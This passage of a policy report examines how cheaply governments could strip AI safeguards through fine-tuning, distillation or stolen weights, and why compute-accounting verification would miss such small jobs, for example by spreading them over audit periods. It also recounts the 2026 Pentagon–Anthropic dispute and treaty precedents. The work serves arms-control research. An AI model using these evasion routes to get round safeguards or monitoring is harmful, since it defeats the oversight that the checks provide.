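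With this budget, removing refusals was easy, but improving the model's underlying ability was hard. Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. They considered this feasible for a well-resourced actor working privately, such as one searching published code for flaws, but thought it would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

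The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The study was a sensible way to inform that decision, which depended on how much the release would add to what the public could already do. Its threat model left out states able to train a better model, since they would gain little from gpt-oss. This makes the study a poor guide to an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because American and Chinese companies train models of gpt-oss's quality from scratch and either government could draw on their expertise. The absolute results are also dated. Wallace and colleagues warned that, if progress continued, even small open-weight models might reach the "High" threshold.

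### Secrecy, staff and chips

The argument that governments can ignore removal cost relies on published prices, and a government would face costs that those prices leave out.

The most obvious extra cost for a government is secrecy. Researchers remove safeguards openly, but a government that had promised not to do so would have to hide the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protecting AI techniques against the most capable states could require isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, intensive vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect such measures to slow development and fundamentally change how an organisation works. These measures protect a company from foreign spies, but a government hiding a forbidden project would need many of them too.

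Secrecy raises the cost of removal, c, but a removal job is small and governments already run classified sites with vetted staff. How much a government spends on secrecy depends mainly on the expected penalty, pS. Suppose the penalty is $10 billion and the chance of detection is 10%, so the expected penalty is $1 billion. If spending $100 million on secrecy halves the chance of detection, the government has good reason to spend it, because its expected penalty falls by $500 million. Without verification it would spend nothing on secrecy, so most of this cost comes from the inspections and not from the safeguards. Tamper resistance could help a little, since a longer job is harder to hide.

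Skilled people are a more serious constraint, because money can't quickly produce more of them. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. In the United States and China, the people best able to alter a leading model are probably also among the most useful for building the next one, so the work costs the state more than their salaries. But it doesn't take many of them. If ten specialists spent ten days on it, and each specialist's day were worth a hypothetical $10,000 to the government, the total would be $1 million, or 0.1% of the $1 billion prize. They would need to do it only once per model, since the government can copy the result.

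A shortage of such specialists could matter more to a state than the price of computing, though the shortage may not last. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made hacking capabilities much more widely available than 2025 language models had, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit. Hacking differs from fine-tuning, but both involve a lot of programming and troubleshooting, so AI agents may also lower the skill needed to remove safeguards.

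A government that uses chip-hours to alter a model can't use them to train a new one or run the models it already has, and those uses may be worth more than the rental price. At $4 per chip-hour, the $75,000 job takes 18,750 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in about 19 hours, while a state with only a hundred suitable chips would have to use all of them for about eight days. Even if each chip-hour were worth ten times its rental price to the government, the job would cost $750,000, still less than 0.1% of the prize.

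Running the model takes more computing than removing its safeguards. The ten chips needed just to hold one copy of Kimi K3 would rent for a combined $50 an hour, or roughly $440,000 a year, nearly six times the price of the removal. A government serving thousands of analysts or hackers would need many copies. This constrains a state with few chips, but the model needs the same chips with its safeguards intact, so renting them isn't part of the removal cost.

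## Do governments need to remove safeguards at all?

Governments mostly don't need to remove safeguards. Estimates of removal cost assume that a government starts with somebody else's safeguarded model and must remove the safeguards. It could instead have a model built without them, use a developer's helpful-only version, persuade or force a supplier to loosen its terms, steal a rival's weights, or train a copy on the outputs of a rival's model. These routes all have limits, but most of those limits have little to do with tamper resistance.

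### Building a model without safeguards

Adding safeguards takes deliberate work. A developer building a model for a government can skip filtering the training data, leave refusal examples out of fine-tuning, and still get a capable assistant.

The main limit is model quality. To come close to the best models, a government needs a developer with enough chips and experienced staff, and few countries have one. If a state laboratory falls two years behind, its unrestricted model may be less useful to a military hacker than a safeguarded model that is sold publicly. The people who could do the work may also refuse. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

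### Borrowing a helpful-only version

Developers often already have an unrestricted version of a model, because testers can't measure the full extent of its knowledge if it refuses dangerous questions. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the refusals out of a copy for such testing. Moonshot has an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro for comparison. A government with authority over such a company could ask for that version.

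Government testers can already run some models with some safeguards off, without having to defeat them. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the British and American evaluators ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, with the developers' agreement. This setup is not the same as a helpful-only model, because trained refusals can remain after the filters are gone.

This kind of access depends on the developer's consent, and a developer that lets evaluators send test questions to its servers can cut them off at any time. An intelligence agency would want the model on its own classified machines, for work it would not describe to the developer, and some developers refuse to supply that. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised not to give the Pentagon "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models". It added that other AI companies had reduced or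 removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which are rules that the customer agrees to follow. OpenAI was defending its own contract, so its claims about competitors need checking against other evidence.

### Taking a rival's model

A government with no willing supplier at home can steal a foreign model's weights. This gives it a complete copy of the model, without the filters but with the trained refusals. Unless it steals the helpful-only version, it still has to remove the refusals, which costs little compared with the theft.

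Getting the file out is much harder, and RAND drew up its five classes of attacker with that problem in mind. The file's size helps the defender a little. A closed model the size of Kimi K3 (1.4 terabytes) would take about 31 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, it would take about 130 days. The thieves would then have one version of the model, which would become outdated as the developer released better ones, and they would need enough chips to run it.

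Copying a model through its outputs, usually called distillation, doesn't require a break-in. The copier sends a rival's model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, would cost $25,000. The copier can delete any refusals from the recorded answers before training, so the copy need not inherit the original's safeguards.

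However, distillation can copy only what the rival's model will output. If its filters block every detailed question about pathogens, the state has no detailed answers on pathogens to train on. These safeguards therefore slow the state down in the subjects they cover. They do less where dangerous and ordinary skills overlap, because the state can collect many good answers about programming and train a model that is better at hacking. The state also needs a reasonably strong model of its own to start from, and the developer can close accounts that ask questions in bulk.

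### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments get most of their AI from companies. The best-documented dispute over the terms took place in 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

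American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude Gov had fewer safeguards than the public version. Software on the public version can step in when it detects a harmful request, but the equivalent on Claude Gov only gave each request a risk score, which Anthropic could not see. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

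Lin also described a case in which safeguards did hinder an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for this work, so the agency did not have to bypass the refusals.

The dispute was over the two banned uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of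 surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry to meet defence needs, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

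Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He never used the Defense Production Act, so the courts have not had to decide whether it can force a company to supply AI without its usual limits.

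### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation made under the first law, a 2010 provision on military procurement. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a potential saboteur.

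The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in the challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

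Lawyers disagree about the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief for the government in the appeal.

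On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law stands, the one under the 2010 law does not, and the two sides are still in court.

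### What the other developers accepted

The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and one with Google at the end of April, without waiting for the judges. Both contracts allow all lawful uses, but they differ in who controls the safeguards. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own filters, and its security-cleared staff help oversee the work. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request. A source quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* said Google has no veto over how the government uses its models.

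| Supplier | Uses allowed | Who controls the filters | Uses excluded in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | those in a usage policy, including offensive cyber operations | no blocking filter on Claude Gov | mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | all lawful purposes | OpenAI | domestic surveillance of Americans; directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
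| Google | any lawful government purpose | Google, which must change them on request | language against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |

Elon Musk's company xAI has also given the Pentagon broad classified access. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that military users liked the newer OpenAI models better and found xAI's Grok faster. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic himself, so he was unlikely to say that the change had hurt. Even so, a move of this size in a little over six months shows how quickly a large customer can get around one supplier's refusal when others are willing.

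### What held the Pentagon back

The cost of removing safeguards did not affect any of these events. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to release it from two promises in a contract, and fine-tuning a model cannot delete a contract clause. The Pentagon was already using a model that Anthropic could not monitor, alter or shut down after delivery, so it could probably have broken the promises without Anthropic finding out, at least for a while. Instead, it negotiated, then made threats, and then changed suppliers.

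The restraint came from Anthropic's refusal and from laws that limited how the government could retaliate. Those laws protected the company more than they protected its safeguards. Lin's ruling would let Anthropic refuse without being punished, but she wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and she did not find that it must accept a supplier's restrictions.

The Pentagon did raise a technical worry in court. Its lawyers gave up the claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future update. A government can't remove a restriction it hasn't noticed, even if removal is cheap. But the remedy is to test each new model before using it, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers already did.

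While these restraints lasted, Claude did not become available for the two excluded uses. Anthropic held to its position even though it told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. OpenAI's contract may restrain the government more firmly than Anthropic's did, because the weights and filters stay on machines that OpenAI controls. To have the filters removed, the Pentagon would have to ask OpenAI or compel it. Three days after signing, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance and agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

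However, this gives other countries only limited reassurance. The disputed limits protected Americans from surveillance and kept humans in control of lethal weapons. The rules on Claude Gov already permitted offensive cyber operations, which would probably worry a rival government more. Congress has not set limits of its own, and Axios reported in April that it was far from passing any rules for military AI.

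### Do other governments face the same restraints?

The dispute unfolded as it did because an American company can refuse its own defence ministry, publish its reasons, and sue. Many governments would face much less resistance. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Chinese courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a developer has little chance of winning a ruling like the one Lin gave Anthropic. China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, apply only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory building a model for the army would not break them by leaving out the safeguards.

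Chinese developers may not do whatever officials ask. They have foreign customers to reassure and few chips to spare, and Moonshot chose to reduce its model's hacking skills even though this lowered its test scores. Officials may also have reasons to want military models under tight control. If a Chinese company did resist an order, the dispute would probably be private, and foreigners would have no court records to read.

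Governments have little need to remove safeguards from open-weight models. The Chinese and American militaries can both download Kimi K3, which attempts hacking tasks without any alteration, and no supplier can refuse them access.

A Verifier in Washington therefore could not count on Chinese companies to restrain their government, and a Verifier in Beijing would have trouble relying on American companies to do the same. The Verifier in Beijing might find some reassurance in OpenAI's published terms, but the full details of Google's contract are classified.

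## Which actors must an agreement between states guard against?

An agreement on AI would bind the governments that sign it, but others could remove safeguards too. Companies hold most of the weights, some governments will stay outside the agreement, and anyone can download an open-weight model or try to steal a closed one. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have faced a similar mix of actors for decades and use different tools for each type.

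### Five kinds of actor

| Actor | What it could alter | Who answers for it in law | Instrument that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government that signed | its own models and any it can obtain from companies | the government, to the other parties | inspection |
| Company under its jurisdiction | its own models and their filters | the company, to its government | domestic regulation |
| Government that did not sign | open-weight models and any it trains | nobody, under the agreement | export control |
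| Non-state group | open-weight models | its members, under criminal law | rules on release |
| Thief of weights | the stolen copy | the thief, under criminal law | security |

A government that signs the agreement can probably do the most to alter AI safeguards, because it can draw on its own laboratories and, to varying degrees, on the companies in its territory. The other parties can hold it to account only as far as they can enforce the agreement. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds a country in breach of its nuclear commitments, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so in a dispute between them the wronged party could realistically only retaliate or leave the agreement, and it would need inspections to know when to do either.

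Companies are easier to police because their own government can demand documents, send auditors and impose fines, which a foreign Verifier can't do. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, is an early example of such regulation. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), it leaves leading AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions in revenue, though a public case might hurt more. Domestic regulation also stops working if the government itself wants the safeguards removed, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's restrictions lifted.

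A treaty creates no duties for a country that has not agreed to it, but its members can limit what reaches that country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looks at checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to establish whether exported chips stay where they are allowed to be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone uses the chips for a prohibited purpose. Export controls also keep the chips in fewer countries, so an agreement needs fewer signatures to work. But they hinder training much more than safeguard removal, because a control that keeps 100,000 chips out of a country may not keep out the few dozen needed to alter a model as large as Kimi K3.

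Countries can prosecute the non-state groups they catch, but usually only after the harm is done. The chance to stop these groups earlier comes when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, and with which safeguards. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that developer-controlled safeguards can do little. American rules on release don't apply to a model that a company in Beijing publishes.

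Gangs, disloyal employees and foreign intelligence services, including those of governments that have signed the agreement, could steal a model's weights. Inspections can make the weights harder to secure, because each visit brings a rival state's experts close to the machines that hold them.

### The adversary that verification researchers plan for

Much of the technical work on verification is about cheating by governments that have signed an agreement. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. They expect governments to be closely involved in future AI projects and assume that well-resourced states will be the ones trying to cheat. They ask readers to imagine the most capable states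 (OC5 on RAND's scale) with the chips in their possession and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on evasion.

A government can cheat much more easily if it has physical possession of the chips. Under one proposal, AI chips would prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key stored inside it. A government that owns the chip can take it apart in a laboratory and try to extract the key. If it succeeds, another device can answer in the chip's place while the chip does forbidden work somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably not secure enough against such a government and that better ones would take at least two years.

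The way companies train AI models doesn't show the limits of what a state could do. Companies train their largest models in a few huge data centres when that is cheapest. A state trying to hide a training run might accept the extra expense of spreading it over many small sites, and inspectors who visited only the huge data centres would miss it.

These assumptions explain why Scher and Thiergart want a banned training run to take more than 100 times as long. They add that weaker measures can still help when a regime combines several of them.

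That standard is for a whole training run. One of the measures they find most promising, a limit on the connections between chips, shows how safeguard removal differs. During a large training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights, while a chip that only answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside world. A training run on 50,000 chips would need about 390 such groups, and the slow links between them would delay the run severely.

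A safeguard removal job fits within one group of 128 chips. If the work divided evenly, the group would take about five minutes to complete the 10 chip-hours estimated for a small model in *Deep Ignorance*, and about six days to complete the 18,750 chip-hours estimated for restoring missing knowledge to Kimi K3. The government could then run the altered model on the same chips, since the limit is meant to allow their use for answering questions. Scher and Thiergart designed the limit to stop large training runs, and it does almost nothing to prevent safeguard removal.

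One of their other ideas does rely on safeguards. They suggest that if AI systems come to do much of a country's intellectual work, developers could design those systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. But the state would hold the weights of the model meant to restrain it. In its *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, MIRI accepts that no current defence can stop a determined attacker with the weights from getting around such rules. MIRI also points out that some of the tools would be more than domestic regulators need, because companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law.

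### Diversion and theft in nuclear law

Nuclear law treats a government that cheats and a thief who breaks in as separate problems. The IAEA's "safeguards", an unrelated use of the word, are checks that a government is not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Krawec (2026) describes the process in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. A government sends the agency a list of the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors take their own measurements. Analysts compare both with outside information, such as news reports, scientific papers and what other governments volunteer. Roughly once a year, they draw a conclusion about the country as a whole.

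Each government is responsible for protecting its nuclear material from thieves. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material set standards for international shipments, and an amendment that took effect in 2016 extended the duty to material in domestic use and storage. The IAEA publishes guidance on fences, guards and access controls, and sends advisers to governments that ask for them. Its safeguards inspectors check whether material is missing, but the host government decides how to guard it.

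The division makes sense because a government that diverts nuclear material also controls the guards. It can order the gate opened to take plutonium from its own reactor, so better fences don't help, and only accounting by an outsider will reveal the loss. When the threat is a thief, the government and the guards both want to keep the plutonium secure.

The two tasks still overlap. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch nuclear plant near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took small amounts at a time because he knew the plant's accounts allowed for a few per cent of loss in processing. Police arrested him by chance while investigating his acquaintances for another theft. Accurate accounts would have helped the plant catch him, just as they help inspectors catch a government that diverts material.

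One problem with applying this scheme to weights is that copying them leaves the original in place. Smirnov's uranium was missing from the plant, even if nobody noticed, but if a thief copies a model, or a government copies one to a secret site, the accounts still balance. Krawec proposes an AI counterpart to the nuclear inventory that lists the chips, servers and networking equipment in each data centre. This could show that chips had moved, but not which copy of a model they were running. Krawec also rates it as hard to achieve for now, because it would need a central body with the power to demand the lists.

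Someone who steals an AI model takes a copy, so inspectors who arrive afterward won't find anything missing. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely more on security than nuclear agreements do, and the best time to act is before the copy leaves the building.

### Making governments answer for private actors

Guarding existing weapons material is not enough if a private group can make its own. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released sarin, a nerve agent they had made themselves, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

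The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies to such groups through their governments. Article VII requires each member state to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, to back the ban with criminal penalties, and to apply those penalties to its citizens abroad. Each state must also set up a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as government sites, under an agreement with the host government, which must make the companies cooperate.

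The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after investigators exposed a network that had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the former head of Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory, ran the network. The resolution forbids governments to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to outlaw private attempts to make, acquire or use such weapons. Governments must also account for related materials, guard them and control their export.

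The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including countries that never signed the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An AI agreement between the United States and China would bind only those two countries unless they took it to the Council, where both hold permanent seats. Resolution 1540 is weak on verification, however, because its committee collects governments' reports on their own laws but can't inspect anything.

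Resolution 1540 may already apply to AI. Its definition of related materials includes technology on a country's own control lists that someone could use to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In January 2025 the United States published a rule adding the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export controls, then dropped it in May before most of it took effect. If a country had such a rule in force, a lawyer could argue that the resolution required that country to guard the weights.

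A similar duty in an AI agreement would change what the Verifier has to check. Each government would promise to regulate its own companies and prosecute its own criminals, and the Verifier would examine that government's laws, test records and enforcement. The domestic regulator would have to decide which models were safe to publish, and knowing the cost of removing their safeguards would help.

### When a company is a cover

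This scheme assumes that the government wants to stop its private actors, but the government may be using them. The Soviet Union championed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then ran much of a secret weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation outwardly part of the civilian pharmaceutical industry. The treaty has never had inspectors.

Khan was harder to classify as a state or non-state actor. He had held a central role in a government programme, but Pakistan's leaders denied any part in his sales. In February 2004 he took the blame on television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A government that is caught can make almost anyone appear to fit that definition by denying that it authorised them.

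The same problem is more common in hacking. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with breaking into email accounts, sometimes at the request of Chinese security agencies and sometimes on their own initiative. According to the prosecutors, the agencies paid the company between $10,000 and $75,000 for each inbox. A company that is both a government contractor and a freelance criminal could plausibly alter an open-weight model for its own use, then sell the results to a ministry that never asked how it got them.

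General international law makes it hard to hold a government responsible for what such a company does. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a private group's act counts as the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice had already applied a strict version of this test in 1986, when it declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the evidence did not show that it had effective control over the operations in question. A government that merely buys from a company like i-Soon might escape responsibility for the same reason.

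An agreement can close this gap by making states responsible for their companies' conduct whether or not they control the companies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, and requires it to authorise and supervise the companies. A similar clause on AI would stop a government from excusing a violation by saying that a company had acted alone. The violation would still have to be detected, and a state that expected to be held responsible for its companies' conduct would have one more reason to hide it.

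The regime can also track chips instead of their owners. Scher and Thiergart would follow AI chips from the factory through the rest of their working lives, and they care more about where the chips are than who owns them. A front company would gain little under this system, as long as its chips were recorded. The buyer checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe would also help, since a front company has to pass as a legitimate customer.

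Qi Haotian goes further in a response to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Qi, one of the Chinese participants, argues that state and non-state activity can't be cleanly separated, because models, data, cloud services and skilled people move between them. He therefore thinks commitments between governments won't be enough, and he wants industry and research institutions involved. His example is public health, where networks of laboratories, companies and national authorities have helped detect disease outbreaks. A similar network would probably work well for finding criminals, but it is less promising against a government that is hiding something, since the laboratories and companies in that country would still be subject to its power afterwards.

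Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also want public authorities and industry practitioners to help design arrangements that both countries can accept. They present verification as a way to make countries more confident that others are keeping shared commitments. A government that cheats through a front company would undermine that confidence as much as one that cheats in its own laboratory, so the checks would have to cover companies from the start.

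### The risk that rivals most readily agree on

Private misuse is nevertheless politically easier to agree on, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants non-state actors to have biological weapons. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies centre and the Chinese host of the dialogue with Brookings, suggests organising the official talks around three kinds of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks.

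Shih and colleagues similarly expect verification to give the two countries more scope to cooperate on risks that cross national borders. An engineered virus, for example, would spread regardless of who released it.

Much of this enthusiasm comes from people who take part in such talks or favour them. The September summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, but not the protocol that Bessent described in May. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* is more cautious, and includes the view that there is a "small but genuine possibility" of an initial agreement to screen orders for synthetic DNA or set safeguards for models.

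Chan makes the most specific proposals. The two governments could agree on common guidelines for what models refuse to do in hacking, chemistry and biology, so that criminals can't pick whichever country's models are less strict, a practice Chan calls "safety arbitrage". They could share information about people who have tried to misuse models. They could also use a hotline when an attack seems to come from the other country but may be the work of a third party in disguise. The hotline would help with proxies as well as private criminals, though a government using a proxy could lie when using it.

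Common guidelines would work best for closed models, whose developers keep control of the safeguards. With an open-weight model, the guidelines would protect the public only until somebody removed the safeguards and posted the altered copy. The two governments would therefore need to discuss which weights companies may publish. Their interests differ on this, since a strict rule on release would hurt China more because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

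*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical best practices on shared problems, including weapons-related misuse, and leaving out export controls and open-source policy. That may well be the only way to keep both sides talking. But open-source policy is the instrument best suited to non-state groups, and export controls are best suited to governments outside the agreement. Without them, the two sides could still share tests and warnings, but these don't affect what someone can do with weights that are already public.

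A more ambitious agreement could deal with all five kinds of actor at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, partly to reduce the risk of misuse by malicious actors. If nobody trains a dangerous model, nobody can download it, steal it or strip its safeguards. But each government would have to give up something it wants and would need strong proof that the other had done the same, so verification is a key part of the proposal.

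## If cost does not stop a government, can detection?

The coalition's limit on training would work only if each side could measure the other's training. Most proposals do this by compute accounting. The Verifier works out how many AI chips the Prover has and how much work they could have done in a given period. The Prover declares what work the chips actually did. If the declared work falls well short of what the chips could have done, the Verifier has reason to suspect undeclared work.

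Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out how two states that distrust each other could do this. They count chips because electricity has too many other uses, and because stored data and algorithms take up so little space. The Verifier would have to confirm four things:

- the Prover's chips did the jobs that it declared;
- the models, data and code in those jobs follow the rules;
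- the declared data centres did no other large jobs;
- the Prover has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will pick whichever of these the Verifier checks least well, so the regime is about as reliable as its weakest check.

If a government altered a model in a declared data centre, the Verifier would have to notice an undeclared job there. Baker and colleagues suggest sensors that record the chips' power use. An undeclared job on the same chips would make the declared jobs seem to run too slowly, or make the chips use more power than those jobs need. But the Verifier can only estimate, with a margin of error, how efficiently the chips ran the declared jobs.

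### Why a small job disappears

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on small computing centres and even consumer hardware, and using more precise methods. Inspectors usually rely on random samples and approximate measurements, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

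Baker and colleagues illustrate the limit with training data. A rule about 90% of a leading model's training data is within their scope, but a rule about all of it may not be, because a Prover could break it with a small amount of computing. For safeguards, the unchecked 10% matters most, since a few dozen examples can undo a model's refusals. They accept that their limit has a drawback, because a leading model might be dangerous even when only a few people use it.

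Suppose, for illustration, that a government runs 10,000 chips and the Verifier audits them every 90 days. Between audits, the chips can do 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours of work. If the Verifier's accounts are accurate to within 1%, the smallest job it can detect is 216,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a $500 job to remove safeguards takes 250 chip-hours, 1/864 of that minimum.

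Tamper resistance would therefore have to increase the computing required 864-fold for the job to reach the floor. The best recent defences have achieved ten- or twentyfold gains over earlier ones.

| Job | Chip-hours | Compared with a floor of 216,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals for $500 | 250 | 864 times too small |
| The same, made 20 times harder | 5,000 | 43 times too small |
| Restoring missing knowledge to a model the size of Kimi K3 | 18,750 | 11.5 times too small |
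| The same, made 20 times harder | 375,000 | 1.7 times the floor |

Tamper resistance might make removal visible only in the last row's case. That case relies on a crude cost estimate and a gain that researchers have shown only on small models, and a government could still hide the job by spreading it over two audit periods. The smallest detectable job also grows with the size of the country's computing. With a million chips and the same 1% error, the $500 job would be 86,400 times too small to detect.

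More detailed accounts would reduce how much computing a government could hide each day, but a patient government could still hide a job by running it slowly. Suppose the Verifier audited every group of 128 chips every day, again to within 1%. A government could then hide about 31 chip-hours a day in each group, enough to finish a 250 chip-hour job in one group in about eight days. Baker and colleagues estimate that accounts with small errors might need a sensor on every data-centre chip, which means making and installing millions of devices.

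### Checking which model is running

A job too small to show in the accounts still changes the model's weights. The Verifier can detect the change with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. The Verifier can record the hash of the weights that passed the test and later compare it with the hash of the weights in use. The comparison works equally well whether the alteration cost $500 or $5 million.

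But the Prover could load altered weights and report the old hash, so the Verifier needs independent evidence of what the machines ran.

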